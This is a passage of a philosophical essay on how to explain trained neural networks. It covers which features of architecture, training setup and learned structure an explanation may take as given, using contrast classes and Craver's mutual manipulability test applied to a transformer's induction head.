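# Architecture and training setup in explanations of neural networks: what to explain and what to take as given

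## What is fixed before training, what is learned, and what "background" means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. An explanation of what a trained network does can cite its weights, the form its designers gave it, or the way they trained it. The behaviour depends on all three, but hardly any explanation covers them all. The problem of what to leave out is older than neural networks. A match needs both striking and oxygen to light, but people who explain why it lit cite the striking and leave out the oxygen.

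In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill denied that this habit has any scientific basis. He held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that the event invariably follows. His example is a stone that sinks when someone throws it into water. One can say that the cause was the earth, the stone's being close enough to the earth, or its being heavier than an equal volume of water. These conditions are equally indispensable, and which one a speaker calls the cause depends on what the speaker wants to emphasize.

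Mill also noticed that people favour whichever condition came last, because it is an event, while the others are states that may have existed for any length of time. In a network, the prompt comes last. The weights have not changed since training ended, and the design was fixed before training began. This order is a poor reason for an explanation to cite the prompt and the weights but not the design. Mill gave a reason that is sometimes better. He left the stone and the water off his list because the description of the event already includes them, so citing them again would be a tautology.

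Philosophers still disagree about how, if at all, causes differ from mere background conditions, a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* calls "selection". One natural reply to Mill is that if the match had not lit, the most likely reason is that nobody struck it, whereas the oxygen would have been in the room anyway. But this reply gives a reason for singling out the striking, which is what Mill's argument demands. By the same standard, someone explaining a network can't leave out its design merely because it is always there, but doesn't have to include it merely because the behaviour would fail without it.

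### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the design behind GPT-style language models. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives complete pseudocode for one, including its training and use, in fewer than 50 lines.

A transformer receives text as tokens, mostly fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which each layer adds its result. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. An early layer can write information into some of the stream's dimensions, and a much later layer can read it from there.

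Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For the position it is updating, a head computes a query vector q. For each position it may read from, it computes a key vector k and a value vector v. All three come from multiplying the stream by learned matrices. The score of a position is s = q·k / √d, where q·k is the inner product of the two vectors and d is their length. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention:

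aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the share that goes to position j, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the positions i that the head may read. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head adds up the value vectors in these proportions, multiplies the result by one more learned matrix and adds it to the stream. In GPT-type models, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its share zero, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Softmax guarantees that the shares sum to one, whatever values the matrices learn in training.

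A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a fixed non-linear function, called the activation function, to each of the resulting numbers, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 uses GELU as its activation function, while the original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

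GPT-2 also applies layer normalisation before each layer reads the stream. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. After the last layer, a matrix and another softmax produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The weights are the learned numbers in all these operations, and they are the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular prompt: the vectors in the stream, the shares of attention, and the values of the neurons.

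### Sorting the features

Most of what an explanation might cite falls into three categories. The *architecture* is the network's form, which its designers fix before training. The *training setup* consists of the objective, data, optimiser, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), starting weights and data order. The *learned structure* is the organisation that training produces in the weights and that shows in the activations.

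The sorting would be easy if each part of a transformer belonged under one term. Most parts are instead a fixed form with learned contents:

| Part | Architecture | Learned structure |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | Vocabulary size, length of the vectors | Which tokens get similar vectors |
| Attention head | Softmax, the mask, the number of heads | What the head attends to and what it copies |
| Feed-forward layer | Number of neurons, activation function | What the neurons respond to |
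| Layer normalisation | Subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation | How the learned scales and shifts treat different entries |

The same component can also be learned in one model and fixed in another. GPT-2 learns its position vectors, while the original transformer computed them from a fixed formula of sines and cosines. The word "masking" can refer to either architecture or training setup. In GPT, the mask restricts attention and is part of the architecture. BERT, an early language model from Google, has no such restriction. Its masking is part of the training setup, and replaces random tokens in the training text with a dummy token that the network must learn to fill in.

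Networks with different weights can have the same learned structure. In the simplified transformers that Elhage and colleagues analysed, rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, changes the individual weights but not the network's organisation or behaviour. An explanation that cites learned structure therefore has to cite something that this kind of change preserves, rather than the individual weights.

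Authors draw the boundary between architecture and training setup in different places. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that the learned structure, not the architecture, is what matters for explaining trained systems. Their footnote on what programmers typically specify in advance lists the loss function and the learning algorithm (with its batch size and learning rate) alongside the number of layers, the connections and the activation functions. On that reading, "architecture" includes much of the training setup. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, separate the two more sharply. They say the architecture defines a family of networks that differ only in their weights, and training picks one of them. Even so, they class the architecture as a hyperparameter, along with the learning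 rate, the batch size and the method of choosing starting weights.

The narrower sense of "architecture", which excludes the loss function, is more useful here. The loss function plays no part after training, whereas softmax runs on every prompt. A claim that "the architecture" can go unmentioned might therefore be true of the loss function but false of softmax.

*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) compares the architecture to background knowledge in science, the instruments and theories that researchers leave unquestioned while they test something else. The comparison fits a single training run, in which the weights change and the architecture does not, better than it fits a whole project. Stein and Raidl note that researchers whose network does badly on the test data usually adjust the hyperparameters and train again, possibly with a different architecture.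 What a learning algorithm holds fixed is also a separate matter from what an explanation may take as given. For example, Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes an image classifier as a mechanism and includes ReLU and softmax among the mechanism's activities, though no training run altered them.

### Two formulas

Two formulas show how the three groups of features are connected:

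weights = T(architecture, data, objective, optimiser, seed)

output = f(input; architecture, weights)

In the first, T is the whole training procedure, taken as a function that returns the final weights. The data are the training texts. The objective is the quantity that training reduces. For a GPT-type model, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to each actual next token, summed over the text. The optimiser is the rule for changing the weights, together with its settings. The simplest rule subtracts from each weight the learning rate times the gradient, which is the rate at which the objective rises as that weight rises. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

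In the second formula, f is one pass through the network and the input is the sequence of tokens in the prompt. The semicolon separates the input, which changes from prompt to prompt, from what stays fixed. The output is a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, a program then draws a token from these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Temperature belongs to none of the three groups, but an explanation of why a model wrote a particular word may need to include it.

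The architecture appears in both formulas. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, the training routine calls the transformer function to compute the objective for each text, and the routine for generating text calls the same function for each new token. So the architecture affects the output both by influencing which weights training arrives at and by determining what those weights compute. Replacing softmax with another function in a trained network changes what the weights compute but leaves in place weights that training had fitted to softmax. Retraining after the replacement changes the weights too.

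The training setup appears only in the first formula, so it affects the output only through the weights. If two different training runs on the same architecture produced the same weights, the two networks would give the same output for every input. This is relevant to whether an explanation should include training history.

The formulas slightly simplify what happens in practice. The vocabulary consists of common word segments, so the statistics of some body of text shape the tokens before training begins. Text therefore affects the output through the vocabulary as well as through training. Counting the vocabulary as part of the architecture, fixed in advance, keeps the formulas correct but hides this second influence. Writing the architecture as a separate term is also a choice. For any single network, the equation output = f(input; weights) is just as true, with the architecture included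 in f. Formal models of causation involve the same kind of choice. Oxygen counts as a cause of the fire if the modeller gives it a variable, and is part of the background if not.

### Components, background conditions and interventions

A *component* is a part whose activity belongs to the mechanism that produces the behaviour. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give a standard example. A language model that reads "ABABA" can predict "B" using induction heads, which are attention heads that work with other heads to find an earlier "A" and attend to the token that followed it. These heads are components of the mechanism for continuing the pattern. Components need not match the architecture's units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles. Kästner and Crook allow a component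 to be a pattern spread over many neurons or a circuit, which is a group of connected parts that carries out some task.

A *background condition* is something that the behaviour needs but that the explanation takes as given. Elhage and colleagues treated layer normalisation this way in their analysis of small transformers because, apart from a scaling factor that varies, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. They mostly studied networks without feed-forward layers, partly because they had had much less success in understanding those layers, and they called this omission a major weakness of the work. Feed-forward layers were not a background condition in those networks, since leaving them out changed which network was being explained.

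An *intervention* changes one factor in an experiment so that any effect can be traced to it. For example, a researcher runs the network on one prompt but overwrites a single head's output with the output it had on another prompt. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the general procedure as altering the parts of a supposed mechanism one at a time to learn what each contributes. Networks suit this procedure far better than brains do, because a researcher can read and overwrite any number in a network. An *ablation* is an intervention that removes a part's contribution or replaces it with a reference value. For instance, a researcher might set a head's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, before it is added to the stream.

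Knowing whether a feature was learned or fixed before training does not settle whether it is a component that an explanation has to account for or a background condition. Rabiza puts softmax inside the mechanism, although it is fixed before training. The token vectors are learned, but an account of the "ABABA" case can reasonably take it as given that the network can tell "A" from "B".

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability research has generally put describing the mechanisms in trained networks ahead of explaining how and why they form. That may be the right priority for many questions, but Mill's argument requires a reason for leaving out how the mechanisms form, beyond the field's habit of doing so.

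Anyone explaining a network's behaviour therefore has to decide which features of the architecture, training setup and learned structure the explanation must account for and which it may take as given, and be able to justify each choice. The first step is to state exactly what the behaviour is and what alternative it is being contrasted with. Interventions then help distinguish components from background conditions. Usually too many factors make a difference, so the explainer has to rank them and choose which to hold fixed during the analysis. The explainer should check those choices against untrained and retrained networks before asking whether the training history belongs in the explanation too.

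## Stating what is to be explained and against what contrast

Someone who asks why a network predicted "T" may want to know why it did so after this prompt and not after a similar one, or why this network could do so when a smaller one could not. A good answer to one question can be useless for the other, so whether an explanation can take the architecture as given depends on which question it answers.

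### Contrast classes, causal fields and frameworks

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, analysed why-questions by their alternatives, an idea he credited to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson. His example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the speaker means the apple rather than some other fruit in the garden, "because he was hungry" is a bad answer. If the speaker means eating it rather than handing it back to Eve, it is a good one. Van Fraassen concluded that a why-question has the form

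Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?

Here P is the fact that needs explaining and X, the *contrast class*, is the set of alternatives.

He applied this to paresis, a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has paresis, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But someone who has just learned that everyone in the man's country club has a history of untreated syphilis might also ask why he has paresis. Van Fraassen held that this question has no answer. The syphilis contributed just as much to the illness, but it can't explain why he fell ill and the other members didn't, because they had it too.

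J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, had reached much the same rule for causes. A dose of radiation can be the cause of a man's skin cancer if people ask why he developed it now and not earlier in his life. It can't be the cause if they ask why he developed it when other men exposed to radiation did not, because all the men being compared were exposed. Mackie called the whole range of cases, made up of the case to be explained and its contrast class, the *causal field*.

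Mackie thought it generally arbitrary whether we treat a feature as a possible cause or as part of the field, but we can't treat it as both at once. If we say that a house burned partly because of some feature, we imply that it would still have been the same house without that feature. Similarly, if we say that a network completes a pattern because of softmax, we imply that it would still be a network of the kind in question with another function in place of softmax.

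In *Depth*, Michael Strevens starts from a causal story that guarantees the event, or at least makes it highly probable, and removes whatever makes no difference to whether the event occurs. The factors that remain are the difference-makers. He also allows for an *explanatory framework*, which Angela Potochnik describes in *Explanation and Understanding* as a background state of affairs exempt from this procedure. If someone swallowed poison, took an antidote and survived, the antidote made the difference, given the poison. The poison is held fixed as part of the framework, so it is neither a difference-maker nor a non-difference-maker. Strevens treats the oxygen in a fire the same way.

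These accounts differ over what makes a factor background. For van Fraassen and Mackie, a factor that is the same in all the cases cannot be the answer. In Strevens's account, a factor is background only if the explainer puts it in the framework; otherwise, it is tested like any other factor. Softmax would probably pass that test only in an abstract form. Many other functions would also give most of a head's attention to the highest score, so the explanation could keep that property and omit the exact formula. None of these accounts implies that a constant factor has no effect.

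Strevens regards an explanation that relies on a framework as inferior to one that doesn't. If he is right, an explanation that takes the architecture as given is second best. Potochnik disagrees, mainly because scientists rarely try to eliminate their frameworks. Biologists explain the rise and fall of predator and prey populations with equations that take the predation as given, and they seldom go on to explain it in physical terms. She adds that a framework can make a small factor relevant. Most explanations of Mars's orbit can ignore the other planets, but an explanation of why Mars has its exact orbit, given the sun's pull, has to include them.

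Her position suits neural networks better. Strevens's ideal explanation goes down to fundamental physics, which for a network means the physics of the chips, so his ranking gives no special reason to include softmax and stop there.

Contrasts may not be necessary. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that "Why P?" and "Why P rather than Q?", properly understood, can and should be equivalent. Even if that is right, anyone who prefers the plain form still has to write the comparison into P, for instance "the network predicts T after this prompt and not after that one".

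### Five contrasts for one small network

Which features of a network can be taken as given depends on the contrast. In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains a transformer with two attention layers on text in which strings of letters recur. Given the prompt K R T M K R, the network predicts T, which followed R the first time. The researcher can compare this result with a failure on another prompt, at an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights from partway through training), or in a network with a different seed, architecture or dataset.

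| Contrast | Question | What varies, and so can explain | What is constant, and so is background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | Why T after K R T M K R, but not after K P T M K R? | The second letter, and the activations that depend on it | Weights, architecture, training setup |
| Two checkpoints | Why T at step 20,000, but not at step 1,000? | The weights, and the amount of training behind them | Input, architecture, objective, dataset, seed |
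| Two seeds | Why T with seed 1, but not with seed 2? | Starting weights, data order, final weights | Input, architecture, objective, optimiser, dataset |
| Two architectures | Why T with two layers, but not with one? | Number of layers, starting weights, final weights | Input, softmax, mask, objective, optimiser, dataset |
| Two datasets | Why T after training on recurring strings, but not after training on the same letters shuffled? | Dataset, final weights | Input, architecture, objective, optimiser, starting weights |

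The activations also vary in the last four rows, since they depend on the weights.

When the contrast is between two inputs, the weights are as constant as the architecture, so the difference in output has to be explained by activity. On the first prompt, a head at the final R attends strongly to the earlier T, while the other prompt has no earlier R. Explaining how a different letter leads to a different output involves both the weights and softmax. A researcher who compares two prompts and reports only the heads' weights therefore needs a reason other than the contrast for leaving softmax out.

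When the comparison is between two architectures, the number of layers can explain why one network fails. An induction head relies on another head having already marked which letter came before each position. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and can't use each other's output, so a single layer isn't enough for this method. But the two networks also have different numbers of weights, so even the same seed can't give them the same starting point. An unlucky start could also explain the failure, and only further training runs could rule that out.

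A factor that varies is therefore only a candidate explanation. Van Fraassen discussed Hansson's suggestion that an answer is good if, given the answer, P is more probable than the average member of the contrast class. By this standard, vitamin C explains recovery from a cold even if it has no effect on colds, because nearly everyone who takes it recovers. Similarly, the order of the data varies between two seeds but may not affect which network predicts T, so we have to intervene on the order to find out.

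Softmax is in the background column in every row because none of the five comparisons includes a network that uses another function in its place. Being in that column is not evidence that softmax is unimportant.

### How the network does it and how it came to do it

The contrast doesn't always show what kind of answer someone wants. The question "Why T at step 20,000, but not at step 1,000?" has at least two good answers. One is that the later network has induction heads and the earlier one doesn't. Another is that, between those steps, the optimiser changed the weights in ways that improved predictions on recurring strings. Both answers are about something that differs between the checkpoints.

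A *constitutive* explanation, like the answer about the heads, describes how a system's organised parts enable it to do something. An *etiological* explanation, like the answer about the optimiser, describes the earlier causes that produced something. Van Fraassen illustrates the same ambiguity with a father who asks why the porch light is on and a son who replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply sounds impudent if the father wanted to hear that they were expecting company, but it is the right answer if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit. In both cases the contrast is with the light being off, so van Fraassen held that a question also needs a *relevance relation*, which determines what kind of factor counts as an answer.

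The constitutive question about a network is how its architecture and weights produce an output, and the etiological question is how training produced the weights. The architecture can be part of the answer to either question, but the training setup can be a direct part of the answer only to the etiological one. There is still a case for studying training when the question is constitutive.

Some researchers build this choice into the definition of their field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as, among other things, the study of "model-level" explanations. These explain why a network, considered in isolation, has the output distribution it has, which is a constitutive question. Specialists can cite this definition as a reason to leave out the training data, but the data may still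 be relevant to someone who asks why two models behave differently.

### Three positions and the questions behind them

Kästner and Crook prefer explanations that cite learned structure to ones that cite architecture because they want to predict how a trained system will behave on new inputs, largely for safety. One of their cases is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. The contrast is between an apple with the label and one without it. Researchers found the explanation in neurons that respond to both images and text. This explanation can fairly leave out CLIP's architecture because the architecture is the same for both pictures.

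Chris Olah and colleagues found a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters spread over five layers. To check their account of it, they set the weights of a circuit with the same structure by hand, and its responses were very similar to the original's. This is good evidence that they understood what the weights do, and it shows that weights don't have to come from training to do it. But the check kept the circuit's structure, so it couldn't show what the architecture contributes.

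The architecture matters for other questions. Suppose someone asks why InceptionV1 can detect a curve in a corner of an image, rather than only in the places where curves appeared during training. A large part of the answer is that InceptionV1 has a convolutional architecture, which slides the same small filters over every part of an image. Kästner and Crook themselves describe the design of such networks as adapted to the way images are built up from simpler features. Their decision to put the architecture aside is sound for questions about how one trained system treats different inputs, but it would be a mistake for this question.

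In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner argue that just inspecting a model's learning objective, architecture or parameters reveals neither how it performs so well nor what capacities it has. In their view, even a complete mathematical description of the model would, on its own, be useless for explaining what it does in a specific context, so they recommend intervening on the network. This claim about method doesn't favor learned features over designed ones as explanations, since it applies to parameters as well as architecture. An intervention could still show that a feature of the architecture makes the difference. Millière and Buckner also hold that whether such systems could help to model human cognition depends on suitable constraints on the architecture and on how the system learns.

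In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. They discuss sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activations down into separate features. Depending on the experimenter's choices, a sparse autoencoder can split what looked like one feature into several. Researchers often see this as a problem because they assume that a single correct list of features exists. Williams and colleagues reply that different divisions may suit different aims, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception, and that a good division supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Their point about dividing up a network also applies to what an explanation leaves out. For example, an engineer who plans to replace softmax needs an explanation that describes it, while a researcher who only changes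 the prompt can take it as given.

### Whether the choice makes explanation arbitrary

If explainers choose the contrast, and the contrast determines what is background, they may seem able to get any explanation they like. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), philosophers usually look for explanatory relations in the world and give human interests a marginal role at best. Anyone who shares that view will be suspicious of letting explainers choose the contrast.

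Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon (1987) raised a version of this objection against van Fraassen. They argued that he has no adequate way to restrict which relevance relations a question may use. Without a restriction, any fact can explain any other. If he adds one, he has to accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the observable phenomena, which his philosophy of science denies.

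Van Fraassen does say that we use context to choose only among factors that are already scientifically relevant. His philosophy of science may not justify this restriction, but people who study neural networks don't have to share that philosophy. They can accept that some factors really do make a difference and others don't.

On that view, researchers choose the contrast, but what makes the difference within it is a matter of fact and doesn't depend on what they hope to find. The choice of optimiser can't explain the difference between the two checkpoints, because the same optimiser produced both. If a researcher suspects a particular head, they can replace its output in the later network with its output from the earlier one and check whether the network still predicts T.

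An explainer also can't avoid choosing a question by including everything. Van Fraassen denied that an omniscient being with no particular interests would have a complete explanation of anything. It would have the information needed to answer any why-question, but no why-question would arise for it. Similarly, a full record of a network's weights, code and training data may contain the answer to every question about the network, but it isn't an explanation until someone asks a particular question.

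The objection is correct that people can choose the wrong contrast. Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model, which has a new architecture, will also complete patterns. It would learn little from comparing pairs of prompts on its current model, even if the results were accurate, and would need a different comparison. Even with the right contrast, several factors often vary together and all make a difference. Choosing among them requires further criteria, such as how specific each factor's effect is and which factors are normal.

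### Contrasts left unstated

The most common mistake in explaining a network is to leave out the contrast. Researchers compare prompts, checkpoints, seeds, architectures and datasets, sometimes all in one paper, and the same sentence can describe the result of any of these comparisons. "The network completes repeated sequences because of its induction heads" could contrast the network with an earlier checkpoint without such heads, a seed that never produced them, or the same network after an ablation. Leaving out the contrast does little harm in conversation, where, as van Fraassen observed, speakers seldom describe the contrast class because everyone present knows what it is. Mackie thought that a vague causal field was no serious obstacle in science or in everyday life. They are probably right about everyday cases such as house fires.

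General descriptions of explanation don't always prompt researchers to state a contrast. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, describes a typical scientific explanation as an answer to the question "Why did the phenomenon occur?" This wording doesn't mention a contrast, so anyone who uses it as a template has to add one.

A reader can often recover a missing contrast from a paper's methods section by finding what differed between the conditions and rewriting the main claim with "rather than". Suppose a paper claims that a network completes repeated sequences "because of its attention architecture", but its only experiment swaps one prompt for another. The rewritten finding is that the network predicts a particular token after the first prompt rather than after the second. The architecture was the same for both prompts, so the experiment can't support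 the claim, which may well be true, or show that the architecture doesn't matter.

Two published models may differ in architecture, data and optimiser all at once. Comparing them gives a clear contrast but can't show which of these factors explains it, so attributing the difference to architecture requires a further experiment that separates them.

It also helps to check whether the experiments and the conclusion are about the same thing. If researchers test many prompts on one trained network but draw a conclusion about "transformers", they have changed the causal field from prompts to networks. They have examined only one network, however many prompts they used.

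## Telling components from background conditions by intervention

Once the question is clear, experiments can help to show which parts of a network belong to the mechanism. The best-known account of what these experiments must show is *mutual manipulability*, which comes from the philosophy of neuroscience and was proposed by Carl Craver in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). It requires that changing the part changes the behaviour, and that eliciting the behaviour changes the part's activity. In a transformer, this test separates the numbers that change from prompt to prompt from everything that stays the same. It therefore groups the learned weights with the architecture, even though training produced the weights and the designers fixed the architecture.

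### Craver's test

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the test as three conditions. A thing X and its activity belong to the mechanism by which a system S does something if:

1. X is a part of S;
2. under the conditions that the explanation is about, some change to X's activity changes what S does; and
3. under the same conditions, some change to what S does changes X's activity.

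Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. A researcher can disable a touch-sensitive neuron and see whether the worm still backs away, or stimulate it and see whether the worm backs away without a tap. These are *bottom-up* experiments, which test condition 2. In a *top-down* experiment, which tests condition 3, the researcher taps the worm's head and records whether the neuron fires.

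The parthood condition excludes outside causes, such as the hair that does the tapping. The bottom-up experiment excludes side effects. For example, blood flow in the brain increases while people do a cognitive task, but Craver held that preventing the increase wouldn't stop them from doing the task, so the increase isn't part of the mechanism.

Background conditions are supposed to fail the top-down experiment. One of Craver's examples is word-stem completion, a memory task in which people see the first letters of a word and supply the rest. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) reports that he treated the beating heart as a background condition of this task, not a component, even though the task may depend on it. Stopping someone's heart would stop them from completing words, so the heart passes the bottom-up experiment. But showing them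 a word stem hardly changes their heartbeat, so the heart fails the top-down experiment.

It is less clear that failing one experiment is enough to exclude the heart. Craver's rule was that a part is irrelevant if it fails both experiments. Craver and colleagues conclude that the status of a part that passes only one is undecided, since passing both is sufficient but not necessary for being a component. Baumgartner and Casini object that Craver used the test more strictly. He excluded blood flow because it failed the bottom-up experiment, and he wrote that neuroscientists use these experiments to distinguish components from background conditions. Baumgartner and Casini seem to be right about how he used the test. In any case, only the strict reading, on which a component has to pass both experiments, would give a reason to leave something out of an explanation.

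### Four parts of a transformer

Craver's examples come from neuroscience, and neither he nor these critics apply the test to a transformer. The application here is new, so they aren't responsible for its results.

The two-layer network predicts T after K R T M K R but not after K P T M K R. In a bottom-up experiment, the researcher gives it K R T M K R and changes something inside the network. In a top-down experiment, the researcher switches the input from K P T M K R to K R T M K R, so that the network completes the pattern, and records what changes inside.

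The induction head in the second layer passes easily. It is part of the network, and if the researcher overwrites its output with the output it had on K P T M K R, the network stops predicting T. Switching the input to K R T M K R also changes what the head does, because at the final R it now attends to the earlier T.

The scale factor of layer normalisation, the standard deviation by which it divides each vector, also passes. Suppose a head's scores for three positions are 2, 1 and 0, so that the first position gets about two thirds of its attention. If the researcher multiplies the scale factor by ten at every position, the queries and keys become ten times smaller (ignoring any learned shifts). The scores fall to 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and the head attends almost equally to all three positions, so it can't pick out the T. The scale factor also changes with the prompt. At the earlier T, for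 example, the first layer has added information about the preceding letter, which is R in one prompt and P in the other, and the two vectors will almost never have exactly the same standard deviation.

The wiring between the layers passes only the bottom-up experiment. If the second layer can't read what the first layer wrote, the induction head can't find the letter that followed R. The wiring fails the top-down experiment because the second layer reads from the stream after the first layer has written to it, whatever the prompt. The shares of attention, which are a kind of temporary wiring between positions, do change with the prompt.

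A learned weight gives the same result as the wiring. A single weight might make too little difference to notice, so the example here is the whole matrix that produces the induction head's queries. No prompt changes this matrix, but setting it to zero makes every score zero, and the head then spreads its attention evenly and loses the T.

On the strict reading, the head's activity and the scale factor are components, while the wiring and the weights are background conditions. This division differs from the one between learned and pre-specified features, because the weights are learned and the scale factor comes from a formula that training doesn't alter. Someone who leaves the architecture out of an explanation because it doesn't change while the network runs would have to leave out the weights too. That would be a problem for Kästner and Crook, who want explanations to cite learned structure.

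This result occurs because the top-down experiment compares two prompts on a network whose weights and wiring stay the same. The strict test therefore has a contrast between prompts built into it, which makes it a poor guide to questions that compare two checkpoints or two architectures.

We should also be suspicious of how easily the scale factor passed. If a difficult word made someone's heart beat slightly faster, the heart would pass both experiments too, but we wouldn't conclude that it was part of the mechanism of memory. The test requires only that some change in the part affects the behaviour and some change in the behaviour affects the part, even if one change is enormous and the other tiny.

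### Organisation and set-up conditions

A mechanist can reply that the wiring and the weights don't have to pass the test by themselves. Craver's standard for a good constitutive explanation covers components and their activities, and also their relevant properties and organisation. On this view, the query matrix is a property of the induction head rather than a separate part, much as the shape of an ion channel is a property of the channel, and it explains why the head attends where it does. The order of the layers is part of how the heads are organised, so it and the query matrix can both belong in the explanation without having to change with the prompt.

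This reply is convincing, and it puts some of the architecture back in the explanation. An explanation of how the network completes the pattern has to mention that the induction head comes after the head that marks preceding letters. It can also mention softmax, the rule for turning the head's scores into shares. A third layer that made no difference to the prediction would still be left out. So would the heart in the memory task, because the reply covers only the properties and organisation of parts that have already passed, and the heart hasn't. But the reply applies equally to learned and designed features, so it gives no reason to cite the weights and omit the architecture.

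Rabiza follows mechanists who describe a mechanism as entities and activities that lead from *set-up conditions* to termination conditions. In his convolutional image classifier, neurons, circuits, filters and layers are entities, and the activities include convolution, pooling, ReLU and softmax. The set-up conditions for classifying an image include initialising the model's parameters, and the process ends when softmax produces a probability for each class.

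Rabiza presumably means loading the trained weights when he refers to initialising the network, because a network that classifies images for its users has already been trained. Initialising usually means choosing random starting weights before training. If he does mean loading trained weights, he treats the layers and activation functions as parts of the mechanism and the parameters as something that must be in place before it starts. This is nearly the opposite of an explanation that cites learned structure and takes the architecture as given.

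This sorting is difficult to apply to weights, because a convolutional filter is just a small grid of them, so the same numbers seem to belong both to an entity and to a set-up condition. It is probably best to treat loading the weights as a set-up condition and the loaded weights as properties of the filters. But then we can't leave the weights out of an explanation merely because they are loaded before the mechanism starts.

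### Whether anyone can intervene on a whole

Several philosophers have argued that nobody could carry out the top-down half of Craver's original test. Craver took the notion of an ideal intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention on A with respect to B may change B only by changing A. If an intervention changes B by some other route, it doesn't show that A affects B.

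Baumgartner and Casini argue in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017) that no intervention on a whole can meet this requirement. A behaviour can't change unless at least one of its components changes too. Suppose a researcher changes the behaviour and a component changes with it. The change in the behaviour didn't cause the change in the component, because a whole overlaps with its parts and mechanists hold that causes must be distinct from their effects. The intervention must therefore have changed the component by a separate route, so it wasn't ideal. The same argument applies to every behaviour and component, so nothing could pass the test.

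For a network, this mainly shows that Craver worded the test badly. When a researcher switches prompts, the new tokens change the first layer's activations, these change the induction head's activity, and the head changes the prediction. The completed pattern doesn't in turn affect the head. The experiment still shows that the prompt affects the head.

Baumgartner and Casini also conclude, more strongly, that no experiment can settle whether something is a component. Even the best data will also fit a model in which the part and the behaviour merely share causes. We can only infer that the part is a component, on the grounds that this would best explain why nobody manages to change the behaviour without changing its parts.

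Others have tried to repair the test. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, accept interventions that change a whole and a part together, provided they target only one thing at each level. Switching the prompt doesn't meet this condition because it changes many activations at once. Overwriting a single head's output comes much closer. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018), relates the component to temporal parts of the behaviour instead of the whole. In a network, for instance, the head's activity could be an effect of reading the prompt and a cause of the final prediction.

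Another way to change what a network does as a whole is to retrain it. Retraining changes the weights but not the order of the layers, so a top-down experiment that used it would seem to separate learned features from pre-specified ones, which switching prompts doesn't do. Baumgartner and Casini make a similar point about the worm. Tapping its head changes only the input to its behaviour, whereas changing the behaviour itself would require something like rewiring its brain.

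Retraining can't serve as a top-down experiment, because it changes the behaviour by changing the weights. An engineer could also change the behaviour by rewiring the layers, and then the wiring would pass the same test. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, makes the general point that the top-down condition becomes trivial if we may change a whole by changing one of its parts. She finds a better reading in Craver's own work, on which the experimenter sets the inputs to the whole mechanism, which for a network means choosing the prompt.

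### Choosing which parts to test

Franklin-Hall's main objection is that mechanists haven't explained how to choose among the many true descriptions of the same system. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters at one end when it is exposed to them at the other. Textbooks explain this by describing membranes, channels and the flow of ions. She imagines someone who instead divides the neuron into four chunks and says that each chunk changes the next. This description is true but explains the neuron badly, even though each chunk passes Craver's test. Changing the input to a chunk can change what the neuron releases, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitters changes what each chunk does.

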